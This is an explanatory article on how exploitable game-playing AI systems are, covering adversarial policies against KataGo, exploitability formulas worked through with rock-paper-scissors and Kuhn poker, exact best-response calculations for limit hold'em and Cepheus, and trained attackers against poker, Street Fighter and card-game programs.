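# Robustness to exploitation in AI systems that face human or machine opponents

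## What it means to exploit an AI player

An AI system that plays, bargains or competes against others is robust to exploitation to the extent that no opponent, however well prepared, can find a way of playing that beats it repeatedly. Research on the board game Go has shown that a highly skilled system can still be very exploitable. People easily confuse robustness with skill because a system that wins nearly all its games appears to have no serious weakness.

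In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program that learned the game by playing against itself, is far stronger than any person. When Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, met KataGo in July 2026, he took a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points, because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He had studied the program for months, and he won the series 2–1. Afterwards he said he still could not be confident of beating it consistently with that head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

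A few years earlier, some programs that play Go badly had beaten KataGo with no head start. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it. One of them won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to outplay the best professionals. Yet Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, beat the attacking program twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. FAR AI, the research organisation behind the project, lists both results on its *Human games* page. The three players can't be ranked by skill, because the novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice.

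### The basic terms

Rock-paper-scissors has the same loop and is small enough to work out by hand. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. The payoffs are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is the other side's loss.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a player uses to choose its next move based on what it has seen so far. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" is a policy. So is "throw whatever would have beaten the opponent's last throw", which produces different throws against different people although the rule never changes. A system may therefore still react to the researchers testing it when they hold its policy fixed.

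The best response to a policy is the policy that earns the most against it. Against "always rock" it is "always paper", which earns +1 on every throw. The reactive rule, which throws whatever beats the attacker's previous throw, is no safer. If the attacker has just thrown rock, the target will throw paper, so the attacker throws scissors and wins. The target will then throw rock, so the attacker throws paper, and from the second throw onwards the attacker never loses.

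Suppose a player throws each shape at random, one time in three. An opponent who throws rock wins a third of the time, loses a third and ties a third, for an average of 0. Paper, scissors and any pattern of the three shapes also average 0, so no best response earns more than that. Two players who both play this way are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability*, an equilibrium policy guarantees its owner, on average, at least the payoff that perfect play by both sides would give, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. Exploitability is how much more than that payoff a best response earns. It is 0 for the player who throws at random and one point per throw for a player who always throws rock.

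The guarantee holds only if the throws are random, and people are bad at randomising. MIT Technology Review's *How to Win at Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2014) reported large-scale measurements in which human players fell into a pattern that an opponent could use. *Rock Paper Scissors is Not Solved in Practice* describes a workaround in which the player memorises digits of pi, divides each by three and uses the remainder to pick the throw. The throws look random unless the opponent recognises the sequence, in which case the opponent knows every throw in advance and the policy loses as completely as "always rock" does. Also, if the rule uses all ten digits, four of them (0, 3, 6 and 9) leave no remainder, so one shape turns up about 40% of the time. Even an opponent who does not recognise the sequence can then earn about 0.1 per throw by always playing the shape that beats it.

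### Strength and robustness

Suppose 99 of every 100 rock-paper-scissors players always throw scissors and the other always throws paper. Always throwing rock wins 99% of games against this population and averages +0.98, and no other policy does better. But it loses every game to anyone who plays paper. The paper player loses 99% of the time and ranks last. The Go result has the same structure, because the player who always beats the champion loses to almost everybody else.

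An AI player's strength is its average result against the opponents it happens to meet, while its robustness to exploitation is its result against the opponent that does best against it. Strength can therefore change when the population of opponents changes, even if the player's policy stays the same. The worst-case result depends only on the policy and the rules of the game.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured both quantities on 43 programs from two competitions held in the early 2000s. Each match lasted 1,000 throws. The programs ranged from one that always throws rock to Greenberg, the winner of the second competition. Greenberg keeps a set of predictions about its opponent and acts on whichever has been working. The table gives each player's average result against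 the whole population and its average loss to the program that did best against it.

| Player | Average result per 1,000 throws | Loss to its worst opponent among the 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | +288.2 | 3.7 |
| Iocaine Powder | +255.0 | 5.0 |
| Phasenbott | +232.3 | 111.7 |
| Shofar | +152.0 | 16.9 |
| Equal thirds | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 |

"Always rock" is the best possible policy among the scissors players and does terribly among programs that look for patterns, but its worst case is the same in both populations. Phasenbott would rank above Shofar on average results, though its loss to its worst opponent is more than six times as large as Shofar's. The small figures in the last column deserve little weight. Equal thirds has a true worst case of zero but scored 9.3, which Lanctot and colleagues attribute partly to taking the maximum of many noisy averages. The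 larger figures may be too low, because a player's worst opponent may not be among the 43. When the team trained learning programs against each competitor separately, the trained opponents won 420 points per match on average, compared with 316 for the most damaging program already in the population.

Equal thirds is perfectly safe, but it never profits from an opponent's mistakes. It earns 0 against both Greenberg and "always rock". Lanctot and colleagues argue that a good player should both beat weak opponents and lose little to strong ones. These goals can conflict, because any departure from equal thirds that exploits one opponent can be exploited by another.

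A player's worst-case result can be a poor measure of how good it is. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to their best response, so both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is the better player. The researchers suggest also measuring how hard the winning line is to find, for instance by how much training an attacker needs before it succeeds.

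Average results can go out of date. In the scissors population, "always rock" earns on average the share of scissors players minus the share of paper players. If scissors players notice and switch to paper, that average falls, reaching zero when the two groups are the same size. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. The program played anonymously on a popular website and ranked 17th of 901 players. The team still tested the program's exploitability separately, because one that does well against today's players may do poorly once they have adapted to it.

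### Loops and self-play

Non-transitivity means that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. It is a problem for any method that measures progress by wins over earlier opponents, including self-play, in which a system learns from games against current or past copies of itself. For example, a learner that begins with "always rock" and at each step trains until it beats its latest version will move to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version always beats the one before, but none is harder to exploit than the first. A learner that responds to the average of all its past versions does better, because that average moves towards equal thirds of rock, paper and scissors. Idealised forms of self-play do converge on a Nash equilibrium, as Wang and colleagues point out, and this gave some reason to hope that systems trained this way would be robust.

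Some researchers had also argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so loops should be rare near the top. Yet KataGo, which is superhuman, is part of one: it beats the novice, the novice beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. One of KataGo's developers, commenting under *Beyond the Board*, a post on attempts to repair the program, attributes the weakness to the positions KataGo meets in training. Self-play explores ordinary fights fairly well but rarely produces the shapes that attackers steer towards, so the program has had too little practice at them. The KataGo project guards against loops in its own ratings by using games among a variety of networks, "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". It also warns that the ratings may be slightly inflated, because the only opponents are other KataGo networks.

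Wang and colleagues treat a win over an AI player as a real exploit when the attacker loses to other players whom the target beats. Such an attacker must be using some specific weakness in the target. If someone cheaply trained a program that was simply better at Go than KataGo, Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call it an attack. Exploitability as game theorists define it, however, counts losses to a better all-round player in the same way as losses to a specialist.

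### What the attacker may do

An attacker who exploits an AI player is an opponent in the same game and makes only legal moves. Wang and colleagues' programs could place stones or pass, as any player can. Much earlier work on attacking game-playing systems instead altered what the system observes, in the way that small changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. One team in 2022 got KataGo to play badly by adding two stones to the position. Wang and colleagues reject that set-up, since an attacker who could choose the other side's moves could make it resign. Breaking into the computer that runs the system, or cheating at the game, doesn't count as exploitation either. Those are serious problems, but a rock-paper-scissors system that always plays rock could be secure against all of them and still lose every game to an opponent who plays paper.

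One of the Go attackers beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by inducing it to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The win counts as exploitation because KataGo had been trained and configured to use those rules, even though human players might call it a technicality.

Whether an attack counts as exploitation depends on what the attacker does, not on how much the attacker knows. Wang and colleagues' programs trained with access to a copy of KataGo's neural network. They could submit any position to it and see the output, but not the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a system has that much access, and running a copy does not change the system that plays the actual game. At the other extreme, an attacker may have only a few old games to study.

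### Who the opponents may be

An attacker can be a program trained against one target or a person with time and many attempts. The program that beat KataGo was trained with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, a small amount for a company, though not for a hobbyist. FAR AI reports that Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team that trained the attacker, studied its games and then, with no computer help during play, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available at the time on an online Go server.

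Opponents who share what they learn may be the most dangerous, because only one of them has to discover a weakness. After the attack became public, other people used it to beat KataGo and four other strong Go programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and analysed games with it for years before then, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Ordinary use, even by many people, is a poor way to find such flaws, because most users are trying to play well or to learn and have no reason to seek out the odd positions where the program fails.

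The same test applies outside board games, wherever other people gain from a system's mistakes. Wang and colleagues mention automated trading and self-driving cars. Gray and colleagues point to business negotiation, politics and traffic, where the parties have some interests in common and the guarantees of two-player zero-sum games no longer hold. A purchasing program that raises its offer after every refusal can be exploited in much the same way as "always rock". Most sellers will accept a fair price and never notice the pattern, but one who does can keep refusing until the program reaches its limit.

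## Exploitability: definition and exact calculation

Many games give the two sides different roles. White moves first in chess, and the dealer has an advantage in two-player poker. A program needs a policy for each seat, and it may be much easier to beat in one than the other. Exploitability is therefore an average over both seats.

### The formula

Suppose the target plays the policy π₁ when it sits in the first seat and π₂ when it sits in the second. Write J(x, y) for the average payoff to the first seat when policy x plays there against policy y. The game is zero-sum, so the second seat's average payoff is −J(x, y). Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give this formula in slightly different symbols:

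exploitability = ½ × [ max J(a, π₂) − min J(π₁, b) ]

Here a is any policy the attacker could play in the first seat, and the max is the most it can earn against π₂. The policy b is any policy the attacker could play in the second seat, and the min is the least it can leave the target with. The attacker earns whatever the target loses, so subtracting the min adds the attacker's earnings from the second seat. Half the total is the attacker's average earnings per game when it plays half its games in each seat.

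The payoff from perfect play cancels out of the formula. Let v be the first seat's average payoff when both sides play perfectly. An attacker in the first seat earns J(a, π₂) − v more than perfect play would give it. In the second seat, perfect play gives −v, so the attacker earns v − J(π₁, b) more. The two amounts add up to J(a, π₂) − J(π₁, b), which does not contain v. As Timbers and colleagues point out, researchers can therefore measure how exploitable a policy is without first working out perfect play.

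Some researchers leave out the halving and call the result NashConv, which is twice the exploitability. Holeček and Lisý (2026) report NashConv in *NashDreamer*, so readers who compare figures across papers need to check which quantity each one uses. For games with any number of players, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, average the amounts each player could gain by switching to a best response. In two-player zero-sum games, this average equals the exploitability given by the formula above.

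### A flaw that head-to-head results miss

For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might throw rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always throws rock wins 30% of games and loses 30%, for an average of 0. One who always throws scissors wins 30% and loses 40%, for an average of −0.1. One who always throws paper wins 40% and loses 30%, for an average of +0.1. Any mixture of the three earns a weighted average of these results, so "always paper" is a best response. Because the players throw at the same time, the two seats are identical. The maximum in the formula is therefore 0.1 and the minimum is −0.1, so half the gap is 0.1.

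Two copies of this player tie on average. The player also ties with equal thirds, as every player does, and with "always rock". It beats "always scissors" by 0.1 per game. In a tournament against the last three opponents, it would therefore finish ahead of equal thirds, which averages 0, even though equal thirds has no weakness and the 40/30/30 player has one. The 40/30/30 player loses on average only to opponents who play paper more often than scissors.

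Timbers and colleagues found a similar gap in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. They trained a program by a standard method, and it lost about 0.7 points per game to a program that had come close to a Nash equilibrium. An exact calculation showed that a best response would have won about 2.4 points per game against the trained program, slightly more than a best response would win against a player that chooses its moves at random.

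### What a value of zero guarantees

When a policy has zero exploitability, no opponent can do better than break even against it on average, provided the two sides play each seat equally often. In 3×3 Dark Hex, a small board game in which neither player can see the other's moves, a perfect player who goes first wins every game. A perfect player who goes second therefore loses every game to another perfect player, even though its exploitability is zero.

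The guarantee holds even against an opponent who has read the entire policy, because the formula takes the maximum over every possible opponent strategy. Only the outcomes of the random choices have to stay secret. The guarantee applies to average results, so a perfect poker player can still lose for a whole evening because of bad cards.

A small positive exploitability limits a player's average loss. Nobody can win more than 0.1 per game on average from the 40/30/30 player, however well they prepare. Whether such a limit is low enough depends on the stakes. Poker researchers measure exploitability in milliblinds per hand, where a milliblind is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two bets players must make before seeing their cards. A player who always folds loses half a big blind on one hand and a whole one on the next, so its exploitability is 750 milliblinds per hand. Johanson,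 Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, calculated that a player who always raises has an exploitability of about 3,698 milliblinds per hand. They also cite a rule of thumb that a strong professional should aim to win at least 50 milliblinds per hand.

Real opponents usually win less than the limit, because reaching it requires knowing the target's policy and making no mistakes. The least exploitable program that Johanson and colleagues measured could lose up to 135 milliblinds per hand, but they thought anyone without prior knowledge of its full policy was unlikely to win that much. Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games a policy with low but positive exploitability tends to beat its opponents reliably in practice. Opponents in such games make many mistakes that lose money even against a player who is not trying to exploit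 them.

### Calculating a best response

Kuhn poker is small enough to show the whole calculation. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a pack containing a jack, a queen and a king. The first player either passes or bets another chip. If the first player bets, the second player either folds or calls by matching the bet. If the first player passes, the second player can also pass or can bet. If both pass, the higher card wins the pot. If the second player bets, the first player must call or fold.

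Suppose the target, in the first seat, always bets with the king. With the jack it bets half the time as a bluff, and otherwise passes and folds if the attacker bets. With the queen it always passes, and calls if the attacker bets. The calculation starts by fixing this policy. The target's moves then become chance events with known probabilities, like the deal, and the attacker has a one-player problem to solve.

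The calculation then goes through the game tree, which contains every possible deal followed by every possible sequence of moves. Along each branch, it tracks the combined probability of the deal and the target's moves. At the end of the branch, it multiplies the payoff by that probability.

The attacker cannot see the target's card, so it must choose the same move in all situations that look the same to it. Researchers call such a group an information state, which is defined by everything the player knows when it has to move. Suppose the attacker holds the queen and the target bets. The target has the jack half the time and bets with it half the time, so it bets with the jack with probability 1/4. It has the king half the time and always bets with it, so it bets with the king with probability 1/2. If the attacker calls, it wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so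 calling is worth 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 1/2 = −0.5. If it folds, it loses one chip in either case, so folding is worth −1 × (1/4 + 1/2) = −0.75. The attacker should call, because that loses less.

The calculation repeats this comparison at each of the attacker's six information states and keeps the better option each time.

| Attacker's card | Target's move | Target may hold | Attacker's best reply | Chips × probability |
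|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Passes | Queen | Pass | −0.50 |
| Jack | Bets | King | Fold | −0.50 |
| Queen | Passes | Jack | Pass or bet | +0.25 |
| Queen | Bets | Jack or king | Call | −0.50 |
| King | Passes | Jack or queen | Bet | +1.25 |
| King | Bets | Jack | Call | +0.50 |

The last column adds up to +0.5. Each of the attacker's three cards is equally likely, so the best response earns a third of that, or 1/6 of a chip per hand. If the calculation had let the attacker see the target's card, an attacker holding a queen would have called against the jack and folded against the king, and the result would have been 1/3 of a chip, twice the true figure.

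The same calculation is needed for the other seat. If the target plays perfectly there, the attacker loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, because the attacker moves first and the first player in Kuhn poker is at a slight disadvantage. The target's exploitability is the average over the two seats, (1/6 − 1/18)/2, or about 0.056 chips per hand.

In longer games, where the attacker moves more than once, the calculation works backwards from the end. It finds the best way to continue after each early move before comparing those moves, so a single pass through the game tree is enough. Trying every policy one by one would be infeasible even in a small game. Leduc poker has only 288 information states but more than 10⁸⁶ policies that never randomise, as Bowling, Burch and colleagues note in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015).

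### Why large games defeat the calculation

A single pass still has to reach every position in the game. Johanson and colleagues counted 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. At three billion states per second, a computer would need about ten years to examine them all.

They cut this to about a day by removing repeated work. The players' bets and the shared cards on the table are public, so the calculation can walk through the much smaller tree of public events and handle all of the attacker's possible hands together. A player can have up to 1,326 pairs of private cards at each point in that tree, and looking up the target's policy once for all of them made the calculation roughly 110 times faster, by the team's estimate. At the end of a game, sorting the hands by strength instead of comparing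 every pair made that step 7.7 times faster. Merging deals that differ only in their suits, and so play identically, shrank the public tree by a factor of 21.5. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent parts of about four and a half minutes each, which 72 processors could finish in just over a day.

These shortcuts preserve the exact answer, but they depend on the structure of poker and are far too small for the largest games. Two-player hold'em in which players may bet any amount has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, according to Timbers and colleagues, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. For such games, researchers can only estimate exploitability, for instance by training an attacker.

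A slow target can also make exact calculation impractical, because the calculation requires the target's move probabilities in every situation. PsOpti4, an early poker program, plays too slowly for anyone to calculate its exploitability in practice, even though its game, limit hold'em, is small enough for exact calculation.

### Exact values for five larger games

For years, researchers testing new training methods had few games to choose from that were larger than tiny ones but smaller than full-scale poker. Many reported exploitability only in games like Leduc poker, or played their programs against each other in larger games. Rudolph and colleagues find both practices unsatisfactory. In a tiny game, a program encounters the same few situations repeatedly and has to learn them precisely, whereas in a large game it must play well in a huge number of situations it never encountered in training.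 Matches between programs are hard to interpret because of non-transitivity, and each research group picks its own opponents.

The team therefore released software that calculates exact exploitability for five games of intermediate size. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns making rising claims about all four dice until one accuses the other of lying. The other four games are classical and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and of Hex, in which players try to connect opposite edges of the board. All four use a three-by-three board, and neither player can see the other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell must choose again in the classical versions and loses the turn in the abrupt ones.

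| Game | Information states (millions) | First player's average payoff under perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 5.99 | 0.667 |
| 3×3 Dark Hex | 6.07 | 1.000 |
| Liar's Dice | 15.73 | 0.018 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.31 | 0.550 |
| 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.33 | 0.384 |

Each of the four board games has between 19 and 30 billion states, because hidden moves make the same small board reachable in many ways. The software keeps a compact record of how likely each player's own choices are to lead to each information state and generates payoffs as needed, so it never stores the full tree. In Liar's Dice, it uses the fact that all claims are public and the dice are independent. In the board games, it divides the work among processor threads after the first two moves, which can occur in 81 ways. One calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware.

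Researchers can therefore check a program's worst case repeatedly during development. Rudolph and colleagues used the software to compare seven training methods over some 7,000 runs, and Holeček and Lisý used it in September 2026 to test a new method on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. However, Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that four of the five games are rather alike, and a method that does well on them may do worse on other games.

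Exact exploitability values in small games can still reveal weaknesses that ordinary results hide. Li and colleagues used a language model to write game-playing programs and measured their exploitability in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, although they had not selected the programs for low exploitability. Replacing a standard component with one the language model had written, which guessed the opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's moves, raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. An opponent playing a best response can choose its moves to mislead a program that makes such guesses.

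### How exact values changed the picture in poker

The faster calculation gave Johanson and colleagues the first exact figures for serious limit hold'em programs. They found that match results in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition had been a poor guide to exploitability. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, had an exploitability of 300 milliblinds per hand. Hyperborean lost to it by only 3 (±2) milliblinds per hand but had an exploitability of 135. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by 9 and had an exploitability of 399, yet it won a separate event that rewarded total winnings against all the entrants. Its makers had accepted higher exploitability in return for larger profits from weak opponents.

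Four years later, Bowling and colleagues built Cepheus, a program with almost no exploitable weakness. They used a form of self-play in which two players go through the entire game repeatedly. For each option at each information state, the method keeps a running total of how much better the player would have done by choosing it, and the player then chooses options with larger totals more often. Running 1,579 rounds on 200 computers took 68.5 days, the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core. The best-response calculation showed that Cepheus had an exploitability of 0.986 milliblinds per hand, just under a thousandth of a big blind.

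The team also used the separate results for the two seats to bound the value of being the dealer. An attacker playing as dealer can win at most 89.7 milliblinds per hand from Cepheus, and Cepheus wins at least 87.7 as dealer against any attacker. The value of dealing under perfect play must therefore lie between those figures. Half the gap between them is the exploitability, apart from rounding.

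In an extended version of the work, published under the same title, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) compare older programs' exploitability with their losses to Cepheus. Each pair of programs played a million hands twice, with the same cards and the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

| Program | Exploitability (milliblinds per hand) | Average loss to Cepheus (milliblinds per hand) |
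|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Even a nearly perfect opponent wins little from a badly flawed program, just as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often wins nothing from someone who plays them 40/30/30. Cepheus plays the same way against everyone, so it profits only from mistakes that lose to near-perfect play. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its predecessor did, but was far more exploitable. Its developers had computed its strategy in separate pieces, which allowed finer detail but gave no guarantee about the worst case.

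Cepheus profits from human mistakes, although its policy is not designed to find them. Members of the public played more than 3.5 million hands against it online. Bowling and colleagues ranked the players with at least 500 hands using half of each player's hands and measured their results on the other half, so that lucky players would not be mistaken for skilled ones. The top fifth still lost 87 milliblinds per hand, more than a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent.

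### When a game counts as solved

Bowling and colleagues call limit hold'em "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved when someone has found a policy that earns at least the perfect-play payoff from the start of the game. They say "essentially" because their policy, Cepheus, can fall slightly short of that payoff, by an amount too small to detect in a human lifetime of play.

To set the threshold, the team imagined a player who knows the best response to Cepheus and never makes a mistake. This person plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Because of luck, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. The uncertainty in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so after 61 million it is 5 divided by about 7,830, or 0.64 milliblinds. For 95% confidence that the player is winning,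 the observed average must be at least 1.64 times that, or about 1.05 milliblinds per hand. The player's expected winnings are lower, at 0.986 milliblinds per hand. In the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Michael Bowling, one of the creators of Cepheus, says of such players, "They still cannot be certain they are actually winning."

The standard is less strict than it may sound, because on the team's own assumptions the perfect attacker would finish the 70 years ahead in about 94 of 100 lifetimes, and in about 46 would win enough to pass the 95% test. Even so, the attacker would gain only about a fifth of a big blind per hour, while a professional winning 50 milliblinds per hand at the same pace would make 10 big blinds per hour.

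The threshold is also based on human playing speed. A program that played 1,000 hands a second would play 61 million in about 17 hours, and with enough further hands it could show, to any level of confidence, that Cepheus has a flaw. Cepheus would still lose less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average.

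## Measuring weakness with a trained attacker

When a game is too large for exact calculation, researchers can train an attacker instead. They hold the target's policy fixed, let the attacker play against it many times and measure how much the attacker wins. As in the exact calculation, fixing the target's policy leaves the attacker with a one-player problem. A standard way to solve such problems is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and learns to favour those that bring rewards.

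### Why the result is a lower bound

A trained attacker can't earn more on average than a best response. If researchers train an attacker for each seat and average the two results, that average is therefore at most the target's exploitability.

The 40/30/30 rock-paper-scissors player discussed earlier has an exploitability of 0.1. An attacker that has learned to throw paper half the time and rock half the time earns 0.05 per game, which proves that the player is weak but understates how weak. An attacker that has settled on always throwing rock earns 0, which doesn't show whether a better attacker exists.

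A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If an attacker wins over enough games to rule out luck, the target is exploitable by at least the attacker's average winning margin, however crude the attacker's training was. A failed attack rules out only one opponent, while showing that a target is hard to exploit would require ruling out every possible opponent.

The bound holds only if the attacker knows no more during play than a real player would. In the Kuhn poker example, an attacker that could see the target's card won twice as much in one seat. Researchers also need to score the attacker on fresh games, because if they picked it for having the highest score among many attackers, that score is probably partly luck.

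### Local best response in poker

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) built local best response, an attacker that needs no training. It works out which hands the target is likely to hold and then looks one move ahead.

At the start of a hand, the attacker treats every pair of cards the target could hold as equally likely. After each of the target's moves, it multiplies the probability of each pair by how often the target makes that move with those cards. If the target always raises with two aces and raises one time in ten with a weak hand, a raise multiplies the odds of aces over the weak hand by ten.

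The attacker then values each option as if nobody will bet again after the target's immediate reply. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the attacker would beat 40% of the hands the target may have, so checking is worth 40 chips. Suppose also that if the attacker bet 100 chips, the target would fold 60% of those hands and the attacker would beat only 20% of the rest. The bet wins the pot 60% of the time, which is worth 60 chips. The other 40% of the time, the attacker wins 200 chips with probability 0.2 and loses 100 with probability 0.8, an average loss of 40. Betting is therefore worth 60 − 0.4 × 40 = 44 chips, so the attacker bets.

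The method needs the target's move probabilities for every hand it might hold, after every bet the attacker considers. It doesn't need to explore the rest of the game, so it works in no-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount.

Lisý and Bowling used it on four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Two of them, Slumbot and Act1, had come second and third in 2016, when the margin in every match among the top three was at most 24 milliblinds per hand. A fifth program, built differently, distinguished every possible hand but planned for only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all its chips. The table gives the attacker's winnings in milliblinds per hand for each of three sets of options it was allowed.

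| Target | Fold or call only | 56 bet sizes from the start | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Full-card program | −424 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

All four competition programs would lose more than 3,180 milliblinds per hand to a best response, with 97.5% confidence. That is over four times the 750 that a player who always folds would lose. Match results among the top programs had not revealed this weakness.

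The attack also helped to locate the weakness. To keep their calculations manageable, the competition programs sort similar hands into groups and play every hand in a group the same way. When Lisý and Bowling limited the attacker to bet sizes that the Hyperborean programs had included in their calculations, it still won about 4,700 to 4,800 milliblinds per hand, so the losses came mainly from the grouping of hands. The full-card program, by contrast, lost heavily only when the attacker used bet sizes that its calculations had not included.

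The attacker did far better when it was limited to checking or calling in the first two rounds. Without this limit, it bets as soon as a bet looks profitable, which makes the target fold hands that the attacker could have won more from later. Against the two Hyperborean programs, the attacker with 56 bet sizes from the start earned less than the one that could only fold or call, even though it could have made the same moves.

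When the attacker could bet only the two planned sizes, it lost 536 milliblinds per hand to the full-card program. An exact best response limited to those sizes would have won 90. When the attacker could use all 56 sizes, it won 2,403. All three figures are valid lower bounds on the program's exploitability, but the first two make the program look nearly unbeatable.

### Learned best response with search

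Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network that learns to predict the result of a game from any position. Their attacker has the same design as AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go through self-play. The attacker uses the network to identify promising moves, then searches several moves ahead before choosing one.

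Unlike AlphaZero, which trains against itself, this attacker trains against the frozen target. In games with hidden cards, it also uses the target's policy to estimate how likely the target is to hold each possible hand, and its search samples hands with those probabilities. The method therefore needs a copy of the target that can report its move probabilities, and a game with few enough hidden possibilities to list them all. It also takes a lot of computation. The chess and Go experiments ran for a day, using 64 specialised chips to play games and four to train the network. In Leduc poker, the learned attack took 150 seconds, while an exact best response took 30 millionths of a second.

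The team trained its own copy of AlphaZero for Go and for chess. In Go, the attacker learned to beat the copy at every search budget the team tried, though it took longer to learn at larger budgets. The attacker steered games towards positions where the copy evaluated the game as won and passed, then lost under computer scoring rules. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and counted the game as a win for the copy.

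In chess, the attacker beat the copy's version from 50,000 training steps but failed against every version from 100,000 steps on. Those later versions were not strong. Even with search, the copy could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above difficulty level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it never won a game by chance, so it had no successes to learn from. An attacker can therefore fail completely against a target that ordinary opponents can draw with or beat.

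One remedy is to train the attacker against an easier target first. Wang and colleagues did this in their attacks on KataGo, starting with weak versions of the program and moving on to stronger ones as the attacker began to win. Developers usually have such versions because they save copies of a program during training, but outsiders may have only the finished product.

### Attackers that learn only by playing

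A plain reinforcement-learning attacker needs only the results of a large number of games against the target. It doesn't need the target's move probabilities, so it can attack any system it can play often enough.

*FightLadder* (2024), a set of test environments based on fighting games, includes an attack of this kind on programs that play Street Fighter. The researchers trained programs by five competitive methods, then trained attackers against the highest-rated program from each method and against a program that had practised only against the game's built-in opponents. The attackers won between 88% and 100% of games on average. The targets' ratings differed widely. On the left side of the screen, the best program from one method was rated 1,682 and the best from another 1,082, a gap that normally means the stronger player wins about 97% of games. Attackers beat the first 94% of the time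 and the second 96%. People could also beat the programs fairly consistently by blocking and adding well-timed low kicks.

The attacker's starting point can make a large difference. In *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, Haluška and Schmid (2024) attacked ByteRL, the champion program in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI research. Players first choose a deck from a pool of cards and then battle with it. The attack covered only the battles, and ByteRL chose the decks.

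Haluška and Schmid recorded 125,000 games in which ByteRL played itself and trained a network to imitate its moves. This network won 42.4% of its games against ByteRL. They then improved it by reinforcement learning against ByteRL and, for comparison, trained other attackers from scratch. The table gives the attackers' average win rates over five runs for different numbers of card pools.

| Attacker's starting point | 32 pools | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
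|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of ByteRL | 90.4% | 82.2% | 80.3% | 80.1% | 73.4% | 54.2% |
| From scratch | 81.2% | 78.0% | 81.2% | 72.0% | 53.3% | 41.8% |

ByteRL was the same program throughout. A best response would do about as well with 1,024 pools as with 32, because it would know how to play each one. The fall from 90% to 54% therefore mostly reflects how much the attacker had to learn within a limited amount of training. With 1,024 pools, the attacker trained from scratch lost more often than it won, so someone who ran only that attacker might have concluded that ByteRL was robust.

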